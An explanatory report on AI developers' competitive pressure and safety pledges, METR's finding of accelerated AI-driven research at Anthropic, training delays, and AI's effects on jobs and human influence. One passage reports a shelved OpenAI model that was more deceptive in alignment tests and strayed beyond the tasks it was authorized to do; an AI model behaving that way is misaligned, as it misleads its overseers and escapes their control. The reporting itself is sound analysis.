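Before Amodei's essay of September 2026, three of the four companies had made their safety policies depend partly on what their competitors did. Google DeepMind wrote in February 2025 that its use of its own safety protocols might depend on whether others adopted similar ones. In April 2025 OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework, the policy under which it tests models for severe risks, to let it adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI said it would announce any such change and would first check that the change did not meaningfully increase the risk of severe harm.

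The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, from 2023, committed the company to pause training if its models became dangerous faster than its safety measures improved. In October 2024 the company added that it might lower its safeguards if a competitor passed a danger threshold without equivalent ones. In February 2026 it dropped its promise to pause unilaterally. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told TIME that unilateral commitments did not make sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Futurism.

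The new policy still called for holding back dangerous AI, but only while Anthropic believed it had a significant lead, according to Atlas Daily's *Anthropic Rewrites Safety Pledge*, which cites Axios. A critical review, *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, concludes that the policy contains "no commitments, only statements of intent".

Kaplan reasonably argued that if everyone else continues, one company that stops does little to reduce the danger and may leave the lead to someone less careful. But if every developer may relax its safeguards to match the weakest, the least careful company sets the standard for all of them. Countrywide's policy of matching any competitor's mortgage terms shows this risk. Promising to tighten safeguards when others do, as Meta did in its settlement over teenagers' accounts, would help raise the standard instead.

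These revisions are stronger evidence of competitive pressure than the essays of 2026, because the companies cited their rivals as the reason for weakening promises that had earned them goodwill. But they do not prove that restraint was impossible. Anthropic had a chatbot ready in the summer of 2022 and chose not to release it, and OpenAI launched ChatGPT that November and won most of the public's attention. Like Wells Fargo before 2008, Anthropic lost business by holding back but survived. Karpf (2026) judged in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic was winning the race by September 2026.

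### How fast Anthropic was moving

When Amodei published his essay, researchers from METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that evaluates AI models, were already working inside Anthropic. From August 12 to October 29, they had access to internal data and conducted about 15 interviews with staff. On November 5, they reported that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before.

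METR estimated that Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR measured this with Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results into one score.

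The estimate is uncertain. Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyzes the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes other developers' models. Anthropic may have understated its earlier results, which would make the recent gain look larger. Progress may also be faster on tasks that a computer can grade than on less tidy work. METR was confident that growth in computing power did not explain the acceleration, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to the use of AI in research.

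METR's figures provide almost no evidence about whether Anthropic changed course after Amodei's essay, because less than seven weeks of the period METR examined came after it. They therefore do little to settle whether the company was hypocritical to double its pace while its head called for a slowdown. The figures do support Amodei's first reason for concern, and they show how much faster the company was already moving when he raised it.

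METR also reviewed Anthropic's August risk report and agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the company's July models was low. But its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. According to *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026), METR judged that the report's public version understated the acceleration. Anthropic has since acknowledged that it meets its own threshold for AI dramatically speeding up its research.

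Anthropic did not comment immediately on METR's findings, but on December 4 it answered questions from a British parliamentary committee. White (2026), who heads the company in the UK and Ireland, wrote that it broadly agreed with METR's conclusions. The committee also asked about redactions. Anthropic had removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). White replied that the information was commercially sensitive and could speed up other developers, but accepted that removing it made METR's work hard to verify. The explanation is plausible, since a detailed account of how AI speeds up research would help rivals do the same. It also means competition limits what the public can learn from evaluators, even when a company invites them in.

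### Delays and the White House accord

On November 30 Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed pretraining, the first stage of training, for its next models by at least six weeks. The company would use the time to protect the models' weights (the numbers that store what they have learned) and to improve their alignment (how reliably they act as intended). He said no incident had caused the delay and that it would last longer if progress by January was unsatisfactory.

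In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) again described steps Anthropic was taking and made requests of others. The table lists these steps and requests side by side and also draws on *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026).

| | Anthropic's own steps | What Amodei asks Congress to require |
|---|---|---|
| Outside evaluators | It has begun working with evaluators who have employee-like access | Such evaluators at all frontier developers |
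| AI that improves AI | It waits 14 days before using a new frontier model in research on future models | A speed limit that prevents full recursive self-improvement |
| Pace of new models | It has delayed pretraining from November to January | No training or release beyond set levels of capability unless safety has also improved |
| Misuse | It has paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters improve | Risk assessments, and testing by agencies or licensed outsiders |

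Anthropic is also moving more than 100 technical staff, including several of its senior research leaders, from building models to safety and security work.

Anthropic gave something up by taking these steps, and it did so without waiting for its rivals. The steps are still small compared with the acceleration. If Anthropic lost six full weeks of progress in a year and otherwise kept METR's rate of 1.9, it would still advance about 1.7 times as fast as before. The actual loss is probably smaller, because other research can continue while pretraining waits. Some of the measures also serve the company's interests, since protecting the weights keeps competitors from stealing them.

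The delay also fits the February 2026 policy. Amodei wrote that American frontier developers are rarely more than a few months apart, so a company with a three-month lead could wait six weeks and still be ahead. Anthropic has not yet publicly faced the harder test of whether it would wait when in second place.

He called stopping altogether "infeasible and undesirable". He thinks competition, above all from authoritarian states, makes it infeasible. He also considers it undesirable because AI could cure diseases and reduce poverty, and because he believes people can build it safely. He would presumably hold that view even if Anthropic had no rivals. By his account, therefore, competition explains the speed of development better than it explains why Anthropic develops AI at all.

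In September, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a finished model it had planned to release in October, because the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests (Reuters, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, September 2026). The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to the tasks it was authorized to do. Customers would not want such a model, so OpenAI had commercial as well as ethical reasons to withhold it. The company released a later version, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

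Anthropic's shareholders did not visibly punish it for delaying training, although investors had been expected to make restraint harder. Martin noted that Anthropic and OpenAI were both preparing to sell shares at valuations above $1 trillion, and that AI stocks fell in the days after the September essay. Altman postponed OpenAI's listing beyond 2026, saying the company had too much safety work to do and could do it better as a private company. Anthropic went ahead on November 19 and raised $81 billion, the most of any initial public offering. Its shares rose 15.9% on the day Amodei announced the training delay, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). Share prices move for many reasons, so the rise may not have been a response to the delay.

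The US government has also relied mainly on voluntary commitments. President Donald Trump at first blamed "very negative forces" for exaggerating the danger. On September 29 he and the companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's term for all AI. On December 3 the White House said that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by January 31, 2027 (Reuters, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, December 2026).

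The accord covers more of the industry than Anthropic's promises do, and its deadlines let the public see whether companies comply. But it is still voluntary. The banks in the Net-Zero Banking Alliance also had deadlines, and they left when membership became inconvenient. Auditors and safety teams also don't by themselves limit how fast a company may improve its models.

### Self-interest as an explanation

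David Sacks, a technology investor and former Trump official, suspected that the companies wanted regulatory capture, or shaping the rules for their own benefit. On the day of the first essay, he dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. He wrote that if they did not, people would know the appeal was "just another bid for regulatory capture" or an election tactic. Anthropic's delay partly meets his challenge, although it began 11 weeks later and has lasted about half that long so far.

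Karpf agreed with Amodei that commercial incentives could drive a race to the bottom, but objected to letting the industry police itself. He noted that Anthropic was ahead of OpenAI, had been profitable for two consecutive quarters and was preparing to sell shares. A slowdown that preserves every company's position benefits the leader most. Mandatory tests and resident evaluators would also burden a start-up more than a company worth $1 trillion.

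Other parts of Amodei's proposal fit this explanation less well. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes him as saying that a federal law should set a minimum that states may exceed in most areas, and that obeying it should not protect companies from lawsuits. A company that mainly wanted protection would ask for a law that overrides stricter state rules and shields companies that obey it from lawsuits.

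AI developers may have called for a slowdown more because they feared stricter rules than because they wanted to hurt competitors. Senator Bernie Sanders was pushing to make the most advanced AI illegal, and Berkowitz suggests that a public commitment to safety might be the industry's only way to avoid a crackdown on someone else's terms. American CFC producers also expected harsher rules at home when they accepted a mild global limit in 1986. Whatever their motives, their support made a treaty easier to reach.

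Mowshowitz, who favors much stronger measures, doubts Amodei's strategy more than his motive. Amodei hopes for a "race to the top", in which a leading company shows that careful practices attract staff and customers, and other companies then copy those practices. OpenAI's quick promise to admit evaluators is an example. But Amodei concedes that a leading company also speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz replies that if Anthropic's safety standards are still far too low, encouraging other companies to match them does not make up for encouraging those companies to race.

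### The argument from China

Sacks and others in Silicon Valley also argued that a slowdown would let China catch up. Amodei partly agrees, writing that democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead over China, because "unpaced" Chinese projects would otherwise pull ahead. He estimates that this lead is rarely more than 6–12 months.

That limit allows a slowdown but not a long stop. Suppose American companies are nine months ahead and both sides advance at the same speed. If the Americans stop, the lead is gone in nine months. If they slow to three-quarters of their former speed, they lose three months of the lead each year, so it lasts three years. It would last longer if Chinese developers learn from American ones, because slower American progress would give them less to copy. Amodei and Mowshowitz also favor export controls on advanced chips, which could slow China directly.

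In *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), the legal scholar Gilad Abiri disputes the idea that a country must give up safety rules to win the AI race. He calls this idea the "Regulation Sacrifice" and thinks it rests on three false promises. The first is a lasting lead. He notes that the performance gap between the best American and Chinese models shrank from 9% to 2% in 13 months, so a country that permanently gives up its rules would gain only a temporary advantage. The second is faster innovation, but he argues that clear rules can reduce uncertainty and attract investment. The third is greater security, but he argues that weak rules help adversaries spread disinformation, make biological weapons easier to build and lead to the release of systems that nobody can control.

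The third point is the strongest, because a country gains little by being first to build something it cannot control. His first point depends on how AI develops. If rivals copy every advance within months, racing brings little advantage. But if AI increasingly improves itself, a few months' lead could grow, and METR's finding makes that possibility harder to dismiss than it was in 2025. Self-improvement would also make a hasty winner more dangerous, so the prospect of it strengthens the case for both racing and restraint.

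Berkowitz wrote in September that nobody in China was similarly changing their mind. China has nonetheless required security assessments of many chatbots since August 2023 before companies offer them to the public. The US and China have also taken steps toward a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed. He thinks the two countries could most easily agree to ban narrow uses such as making biological weapons. He expects it to be harder for them to agree on testing models before release, and harder still to agree on a limit on how fast AI improves itself. He compared such a limit to Cold War treaties that capped the number of missiles but left each side able to deter the other.

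### Undecided in early December 2026

By December 5, nobody outside Anthropic could say whether its progress had slowed since September. METR's data ended in October, and the training delay began only in November. The company had not published a test that its security and alignment must pass before pretraining starts in January, so outsiders may not be able to tell whether it met a higher standard or ran out of time.

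Rivals had not said whether they would match the delay. On November 29, the day before Amodei announced it, Google DeepMind credited self-improvement for a leap in its Gemini models. If Google or OpenAI overtakes Anthropic during the delay, Anthropic will have to choose between following its own call for restraint and using the exception it wrote into its policy.

The accord's first deadline was still more than three weeks away, and Congress had not passed any of Amodei's five principles into law.

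## Replacing people with AI

Slowing the development of new AI models would not stop employers from replacing staff with the models already on sale. *Unmitigated?* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) cites Census Bureau figures showing that 42% of US companies with at least 250 employees used AI in August 2026, up from 33% in January. The gradual disempowerment hypothesis concerns the cumulative effect that millions of ordinary decisions to use AI instead of people could have.

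### Why institutions serve people

Kulveit and colleagues observe that economies, cultures and states serve people fairly well, though nothing guarantees this. People steer these systems deliberately by voting, striking and choosing what to buy. People also steer them without trying, because the systems need human work and thought to run. A company has to pay staff and please customers, and a government needs taxpayers, officials and soldiers. Kulveit and colleagues suspect that this dependence protects people more than voting does, and that people overlook it because they have never lived without it.

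About 60% of US national income goes to workers, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy. People earn money by working and spend it on what they want, so companies that supply those things grow. If AI did most of the work, that income would go to the AI's owners, and companies would grow by supplying what those owners wanted. Earlier machines took over narrow tasks such as weaving or arithmetic, and people moved to more complex work, which AI may also be able to do.

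Culture depends on people in a similar way. Until now, a belief or custom could spread only through people, and one that ruined the communities that held it tended to die out with them. AI systems that write, recommend and converse could keep such an idea in circulation even after those communities were gone.

Governments depend on people for money and for force. A ruler who orders soldiers to fire on a crowd has to consider that they may refuse. Automated weapons and surveillance would remove that worry.

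Taxes are the clearest example. In recent years about four-fifths of US federal revenue has come from individual income taxes and payroll taxes, so the government gains when people are healthy, educated and employed. If its revenue came from taxes on AI profits instead, the government would lose little money by neglecting schools or restricting rights, and it would have more reason to please AI companies. Kulveit and colleagues compare this to rentier states, which get their revenue from oil or similar sources and can buy the loyalty of the elite and the army without taxing the public.

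The comparison only partly supports the argument. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one, so institutions that predate oil money can survive it. The political scientists Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo (2011) followed countries over many decades and found no general tendency for oil to make governments more authoritarian, though other researchers dispute this. Unlike an oil state, however, a heavily automated state might not need people to staff its police and army.

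### Why people might not stop it

Competition pressures employers to replace people with AI. Once AI makes decisions well enough, a company that has staff check every decision will be slower and more expensive than one that lets AI decide. Employers also pay payroll taxes and follow labor laws for people but not for software. Students and companies add to the pressure when they stop investing in skills that they think AI will soon make worthless. Governments face similar pressure from rival states. Kulveit and colleagues do not estimate how quickly those who resist would lose out, and a company with wide profit margins could hold out for years.

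Losses in one area can weaken people in others. For example, companies that grow rich by replacing workers can lobby against limits on replacement. Using one institution to repair another may also shift the problem. If the state supports people who have lost their wages, they become dependent on it at a time when it no longer relies on their taxes. If it filters AI propaganda to protect them, it gains control over what they hear.

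Kulveit and colleagues argue that people would not necessarily notice this and coordinate to stop it. People would need votes, money, strikes and public debate to resist, and the process weakens all of these. Many of the changes, such as cheaper services, less crime and faster growth, would also be welcome at first. In the paper's simplified model, wages rise at first and collapse only shortly before AI can do every task. By the time most people's pay fell, they might have lost much of their bargaining power. Owning shares might not protect them either. Kulveit and colleagues cite the researcher Beren Millidge's example of English landowners, who were rich when the Industrial Revolution began but still lost power to entrepreneurs.

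If wages can rise before they collapse, the hypothesis is hard to test, because a healthy job market cannot refute it. Aklin and Mildenberger made a similar complaint about the theory of free-riding on climate policy. Each link in the argument is plausible. Kulveit and colleagues do not measure how strong any link is, but they propose measurements, including AI's share of the economy and the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI makes.

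They also admit that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan to prevent the outcome. They suggest requiring human oversight of critical decisions and taxing AI revenue, but expect such rules to be mostly stopgaps. The more a rule costs companies, the more they gain by evading it, and a country that adopts it alone may fall behind.

### The layoff trap

Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas study a narrower problem, in which companies damage their own sales by laying off the people who buy their products. Suppose a worker earns $60,000 and an AI system can do the same job for $30,000. Suppose also that laid-off workers recover a quarter of their lost pay, and that workers spend 80% of their income on the sector's products. Each replacement then costs the sector $36,000 in sales (0.8 × 0.75 × $60,000).

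If *s* is the saving from replacing one worker, ℓ the sector's lost sales and N the number of firms, a firm gains by replacing the worker when

s > ℓ/N

The firms as a group gain only when s > ℓ. In the example, s is $30,000 and ℓ is $36,000, so each replacement makes the group $6,000 worse off.

| Number of firms | Lost sales borne by the firm that replaces a worker | That firm's gain | Result for all firms together |
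|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $36,000 | −$6,000 | −$6,000 |
| 2 | $18,000 | $12,000 | −$6,000 |
| 10 | $3,600 | $26,400 | −$6,000 |
| 100 | $360 | $29,640 | −$6,000 |

A monopolist would keep the worker, but when there are two or more firms, each gains by replacing workers whatever the others do. If ten firms each replace one worker, every firm saves $30,000 but loses $36,000 in sales. A manager who foresees this and keeps the worker still loses sales because of rivals' layoffs, and gives up the $30,000 saving.

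The example leaves out the cost of fitting AI into a business, which rises as a firm moves on to tasks that are harder to automate. That cost makes firms stop partway. Let *k* measure how steeply it rises, and suppose firms stop short of replacing everyone. If s is greater than ℓ, firms acting together to maximize their joint profit would still automate some jobs. Competing firms automate a larger share, and the difference is

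ℓ(1 − 1/N)/k

If s is smaller than ℓ, as in the example, firms acting together would automate nothing. The excess is then the whole share that competing firms automate, (s − ℓ/N)/k.

In both cases, more competition makes the excess larger because each firm bears a smaller share of the damage. Most of the increase comes with the first few firms. Under the first formula, two firms produce half of the maximum excess and ten produce 90% of it.

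More capable AI can also make the excess larger. If AI produces more per task than a person, each firm hopes to use the extra output to take customers from its rivals. When all firms expand equally, none gains market share, much as when rival advertising campaigns cancel out. Consumers would still benefit from lower prices, and Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas acknowledge that their measure of welfare understates this benefit.

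### Why they favor a tax on automation

A basic income pays everyone the same amount, whether or not they have a job. It raises the sector's sales, but it doesn't change a firm's choice about replacing one more worker, because the firm still saves $30,000 and bears $3,600 of the lost sales.

By contrast, a payment only to people who lose their jobs could stop firms as a group from losing money when they replace workers. If it let workers recover 70% of their lost pay instead of 25%, each replacement would cost the sector $14,400 in sales, less than the $30,000 saved. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas caution that their result does not apply to every kind of basic income. They also judge basic income only by whether it stops excess automation, whereas many supporters want it mainly to protect people from poverty.

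A voluntary agreement would need almost every firm to join. If nine of the ten firms joined, they would together bear nine-tenths of the lost sales, or $32,400, and would not replace workers. If only eight joined, they would bear $28,800 and would go ahead with replacing them. Even in an agreement of nine, any member could gain $26,400 by breaking it. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas add that firms cannot easily see how much of a rival's work AI does. They also think retaliation would come too late, because layoffs and investments in AI are hard to reverse.

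They consider bargaining between a firm and its workers and bargaining among firms, but not a contract between a union and a whole industry. In 2023 the Writers Guild of America won a contract that barred the major Hollywood studios from requiring writers to use AI. Such a contract binds rival firms at the same time, and a union can enforce it, so it avoids the main weakness of a voluntary agreement. Few American industries have a union strong enough to win one.

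Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas favor a tax that charges each firm for the sales its rivals lose when it replaces a worker. The tax is ℓ(1 − 1/N) per replaced worker, or $32,400 in the example. This turns the firm's gain of $26,400 into a loss of $6,000, the same as the group's loss. The government could spend the revenue on retraining, which would help displaced workers recover more of their pay and so allow a lower tax later.

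Such a tax would be hard to collect because the government would have to know how many jobs AI had replaced, including jobs that companies never advertised. Firms could also move work abroad, so Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas suggest a border charge like those for carbon. A successful tax would slow replacement and keep the government reliant on wage taxes. If replacement went ahead anyway, the government would get more and more of its revenue from AI, as in the example that worries Kulveit and colleagues.

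### What the model leaves out

The result depends most on how much lost income workers recover. If they soon find jobs that pay as well, sales do not fall and the excess automation disappears. If the new jobs pay better, the model implies that firms automate too slowly. *The Reverse Big Push* (2026), which uses a related model, likewise finds that quick re-employment in other local jobs can remove the effect. Jobs in another region do not help local firms, because workers spend their wages there.

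Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas think workers will recover less than they lose, and cite research showing that laid-off workers suffer large and lasting earnings losses. That research tracks the people who lost their jobs, so it leaves out the income of others whom the same technology helped find work.

The model covers a single period, so it cannot show new kinds of work appearing over time. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026) includes new work in its own simulation, where labor's share of income ends at about 40% if AI creates no new tasks for people and about 60% if new tasks balance the automated ones. The higher figure is close to labor's current share in the United States. The long-run result depends on how much new work appears, which nobody can observe yet.

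Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas argue that studying one sector understates the problem, since laid-off bank clerks also spend less in restaurants. That is true of the lost wages, but the money employers save goes to shareholders, AI companies or the builders of data centers, who spend at least part of it. In an extension of the model in which owners spend half of their profits in the sector, ten firms behave as if there were only five or six, which reduces the excess but doesn't remove it. The model also leaves out central banks and governments, which could respond to falling demand by cutting interest rates or taxes.

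Real firms also differ from one another. A company that sells AI gains from every replacement, and one that adopts AI early may keep the customers it takes from slower rivals. Such companies could gain even if the average firm lost, and they would have good reason to oppose the tax.

If the trap exists, profits should fall in industries where many firms lay off workers at once, whereas technology that cuts costs normally raises profits. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas wrote in March 2026 that not enough workers had yet been displaced for this to show. They describe a weakness in the economy that AI could expose and do not claim that it has caused a crisis.

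### Fewer openings for young workers

The most detailed evidence on jobs comes from the records of ADP, a payroll company. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses them to follow between 3.5 and 5 million US employees a month through June 2026. It sorts occupations into five equal groups by how many of their tasks AI could do.

Between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, the number of workers aged 22–25 fell by about 11% in the two groups of occupations most exposed to AI and rose by about 10% in the three least exposed. The most exposed occupations therefore employ about 19% fewer young workers than they would if they had kept pace with the least exposed (0.89/1.10 = 0.81). A year earlier, the shortfall was 15%. It arose mainly because employers hired fewer young people, and experienced workers in the same occupations show no comparable gap.

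Brynjolfsson and colleagues found no sign of widespread job losses. Total employment at the companies they followed grew by about 6%, and employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations grew by about 4%. More recently, Richardson reports in *Canaries Dashboard* that employment in highly exposed occupations was 0.2% lower in June 2026 than a year before, so a slowdown may be under way.

Rising interest rates could also have reduced hiring, but the gap kept widening long after they peaked. Employment fell mainly in occupations where people mostly hand tasks over to AI, and held steady or grew where they mostly use it to help with their own work. Both facts suggest that AI played a part. But some of the gap opened before ChatGPT, and it shrinks after accounting for education and is smaller in national surveys than in ADP's records. Brynjolfsson and colleagues therefore describe their findings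 as early indicators and do not claim to have measured AI's effect.

Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, looked for the effect in government survey data and did not find it. Unemployment among recent US graduates in June, July and August 2026 was not significantly higher than in earlier summers. It also did not rise significantly compared with older graduates or with young people without degrees. The result was the same when they included graduates who wanted a job but were not looking for one.

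Both studies can be right, because they measure different things. A graduate who would once have become a programmer but now works in a shop adds to the gap in the payroll study without being unemployed. *Graduating into Disruption* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, is consistent with this explanation. Earnings fell by 13% among new graduates with the degrees most exposed to AI, partly because more of them went into lower-paying sectors. Their initial employment rate also fell, by 5 percentage points, which is harder to reconcile with Fairlie and Wu's findings.

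International bodies have been skeptical that AI explains much of young people's trouble finding work. *The Capability Transfer* (2026) quotes the OECD's judgment that the role of language models "appears to be limited", and notes that the European Central Bank attributes weakness in the euro area to the business cycle. AI can also help beginners. In a study of customer-support staff described in *Artificial Intelligence in Finance and the Early-Career Skills Shift* (2026), an AI assistant raised novices' productivity much more than experienced workers'. An employer could respond by hiring fewer novices or by getting more work from the same number.

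The payroll and survey studies do not test whether employers hired fewer young people because their competitors did. The evidence that AI has reduced entry-level hiring in some occupations is therefore considerably better than the evidence that competition forced employers to reduce it.

### Whether employers use AI as an excuse

In February 2026 the payments company Block cut nearly half of its 10,000 staff. Its chief executive, Jack Dorsey, said AI had made many of the jobs unnecessary and predicted that most companies would reach the same conclusion within a year.

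Statements like his have become more common. The outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas tracks the job cuts that US employers announce and the reasons they give. Employers blamed AI for 142,393 cuts in the first 11 months of 2026, or 21% of the total, according to the Chinese financial news report *11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临* (CFi.CN, 2026). That was 160% more than in the same months of 2025, when AI accounted for about 5% of cuts. But total announced cuts fell by 41%, to 692,510, according to the firm's *Challenger Report* (Blumenfeld, 2026). The number blamed on AI is also small compared with the more than 1.5 million people US employers lay off or discharge in a typical month.

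The figures also vary widely from month to month. Employers blamed AI for 20,992 job cuts in November, more than 16 times as many as in October. AI did not improve that much in a month, so the jump probably reflects a few large announcements. Procter & Gamble, for instance, said in November that it would reduce its product-supply workforce by 20–30% by 2030. In Inland News Today's *November layoffs highest in years, report says* (2026), Challenger's chief revenue officer says that consumer goods makers and insurers now cite AI too, and tie it to long-term plans.

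A company that has hired too many people or is selling too little may prefer to tell investors that it is modernizing. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, whom Fairlie and Wu quote, called AI a scapegoat and said that until December 2025 it was not good enough to do any of the jobs that companies were cutting. Andreessen invests in AI companies and would rather the public did not blame AI for layoffs. But executives have said something similar about their own businesses. *90 Percent of Execs Say Oops, AI Didn't Help Productivity* (Tangermann, 2026) describes a survey in which more than 90% of executives said AI had not affected employment, and almost as many said it had not affected productivity.

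Fortune's *90% of executives say AI hasn't boosted productivity* (2026) notes that some companies are cutting jobs anyway. They may be using AI as an excuse or acting on what they expect it to do soon. Kulveit and colleagues predicted that companies would act on such expectations, which can harm workers even if the expectations turn out to be wrong.

One way to tell the two apart is to ask what the AI now does. Human Resources Director's *AI blamed for 112,713 job cuts* (2026) reports that Challenger and the labor-data firm Lightcast advise employers who cite AI to name the work it changes. Salesforce did this in 2025, when it said AI had taken over the work of 4,000 customer-support staff.

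*AI and the Jobs Never Posted* (SmarterArticles, 2026) describes a summer 2026 survey of 1,250 American workers in which about 3% said they had lost a job to AI since 2023, and about 9% credited AI with a promotion or other advancement. The survey could not detect people who would have got a job if the employer had advertised it, and the payroll records suggest that most of the change has come from these unadvertised jobs.

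Overall job figures don't clearly show whether AI is replacing people. US employers cut 6,000 jobs in November 2026, when forecasters had expected them to add 90,000, but unemployment fell to 4%, according to Scripps News' *US hiring unexpectedly stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November* (2026).

### What AI can do of a freelancer's job

AI's ability to do paid work has grown much faster than its visible effect on employment. Mazeika and colleagues introduced the Remote Labor Index in October 2025 to measure this ability. They gave AI agents real freelance projects in fields such as architecture, animation and game development, and had people judge whether a client would consider the results at least as good as a professional's. The best agent succeeded on 2.5% of the projects. In November 2026, Anthropic reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* that Claude Fable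 5.2 had succeeded on 41.3%. Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra each scored about 21%.

Someone has to check each result AI produces, and a person has to redo the failures, so a score of 41.3% does not mean that AI can take 41.3% of freelancers' jobs. Suppose a freelancer charges $600 for a project, and an AI attempt costs $80 including the check. With a success rate of 2.5%, trying AI first costs an average of $80 + 0.975 × $600 = $665, more than hiring the freelancer. At 41.3%, it costs an average of $432. The client saves money on average once AI succeeds more than about 13% of the time, a level that the best models passed within 13 months.

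The index also leaves out projects that require teamwork or talking with the client, both of which are a large part of most jobs. The small effect on employment so far is weak evidence about the next few years, because employers need time to reorganize and most of the payroll and survey data come from a time when AI could do much less.

### Losing decisions without losing jobs

People can lose influence while keeping their jobs. A loan officer who approves whatever the software recommends still counts as employed. Conversely, a company could replace its clerks while its directors keep making every important decision. Job statistics therefore don't measure how much control people have handed over, and the evidence on that is mostly individual cases, many of them older than today's AI.

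Share trading is the clearest case of competition helping to replace people. By most estimates, computer programs have made more than half of US share trades for well over a decade, and a firm that went back to human traders would be too slow for much of the business. On May 6, 2010, automated selling helped push the Dow Jones index about 9% below its opening level, though prices recovered most of the loss within minutes. Regulators responded by introducing automatic pauses in the trading of individual shares, but they did not return the trading to people. People still choose the programs' goals and keep the profits. Similarly, software picks the posts in social media feeds using weights that managers set.

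Governments have also handed decisions to automated systems without any rival forcing them to. From 2015 Australia used a system later known as Robodebt to demand repayment of welfare benefits. It assumed that people earned their yearly income evenly across the year, so those who had worked for only part of it seemed to owe money when they did not. The government had removed most of the human checks to save money. It conceded in court in 2019 that a debt calculated this way was unlawful, and in 2020 it promised to repay A$721 million. Robodebt used simple arithmetic, so it is weak evidence of what AI can do. But it shows that people can take a decision back after several years, at least while they have courts, journalists and voters to help them.

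AI developers have gone furthest in using AI for research that used to require experts. METR tentatively attributed most of the recent acceleration at Anthropic to this use of AI. But in November 2026, Anthropic's leaders could still decide to postpone training the company's next models.

There is early, disputed evidence that AI is taking jobs from young workers in occupations exposed to AI. Some people have delegated decisions to AI, but there is little evidence so far of the broad and lasting loss of control that Kulveit and colleagues fear.

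Most large companies do not publicly acknowledge such a danger. Saeri and colleagues examined public documents from 200 of the world's largest listed companies for 24 kinds of AI risk. Almost none mentioned that AI could concentrate power among those who control it, or that competition could lead companies to deploy it at the expense of safety. Experts had rated both among the most severe risks. A company may recognize a risk without publishing it, and the sample left out several leading AI developers because they were not publicly listed at the time. But most companies adopting AI do not yet seem to recognize the loss of human influence as a harm.

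## What the cases share and where they differ

Companies might not prevent the loss of human influence even if they came to see it as a harm. In each of the six older cases, the practice continued on a large scale after a company or an official body had acknowledged the harm. The table shows how many years passed between that acknowledgement and enforceable rules against the practice, with treaties dated from their signing.

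| | Who recognized the harm, and when | Who bore it | Structure that fits | Evidence that competition caused the delay | Years to binding rules | Harm removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank risk-taking | US bank supervisors, 2006 | Shareholders and the public | Prisoner's dilemma in buyout loans; harm to outsiders when banks fail | Good for buyout loans, weak for mortgage securities | 4 | Some, but governments have since loosened several rules |
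| Engagement-driven social media | Facebook's own researchers, by 2019 | Users, and people who stay off the platforms | Positional competition for users' time; a trap among users | Good for short video, weak for Facebook's earlier ranking | 5 or fewer in the EU, 6 in Australia | Too early to tell |
| Greenhouse gases | Governments of nearly all large emitters, 1992 | Everyone, unequally | Prisoner's dilemma among countries; harm to outsiders from fuel companies | Moderate and disputed | 5 for rich countries (Kyoto); no binding limit yet covers all large emitters | None worldwide: emissions rose 70% from 1990 to 2024 |
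| Farm antibiotics | British government committee, 1969 | People who catch resistant infections | Harm to outsiders | Weak to moderate | 17 in Sweden, 37 in the EU, 48 in the US | Sales down 77% in the Netherlands and 27% in the US from their peaks; effect on human illness unknown |
| CFCs | US National Academy of Sciences, 1976 | Everyone | Harm to outsiders, with fear of foreign rivals | Moderate | 2 for US spray cans, 11 for the treaty | 99.5% of ozone-depleting substances |
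| Leaded petrol | US EPA, 1973 | People exposed to exhaust | Harm to outsiders | Weak | Under 1 for the first US limits, 23 for a US ban, 48 worldwide | Nearly all, for cars |

Leaded petrol seems to be the quickest correction when the count starts at recognition of the harm, because the EPA ordered refiners to use less lead in the same year that it found a danger to health. That count leaves out the previous 51 years, which began when William Mansfield Clark warned of the danger. The lead industry paid for most of the research in those years, and an industry that controls the research can delay recognition itself.

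Competition explains less of these delays than the people involved claimed. There is no strong evidence in any of the cases that it caused the whole delay. The best single piece of evidence is Charles Prince's request that regulators order banks to stop making certain loans, but investors abandoned those loans a few weeks later. The longest delay began while patents protected the Ethyl Corporation from rivals.

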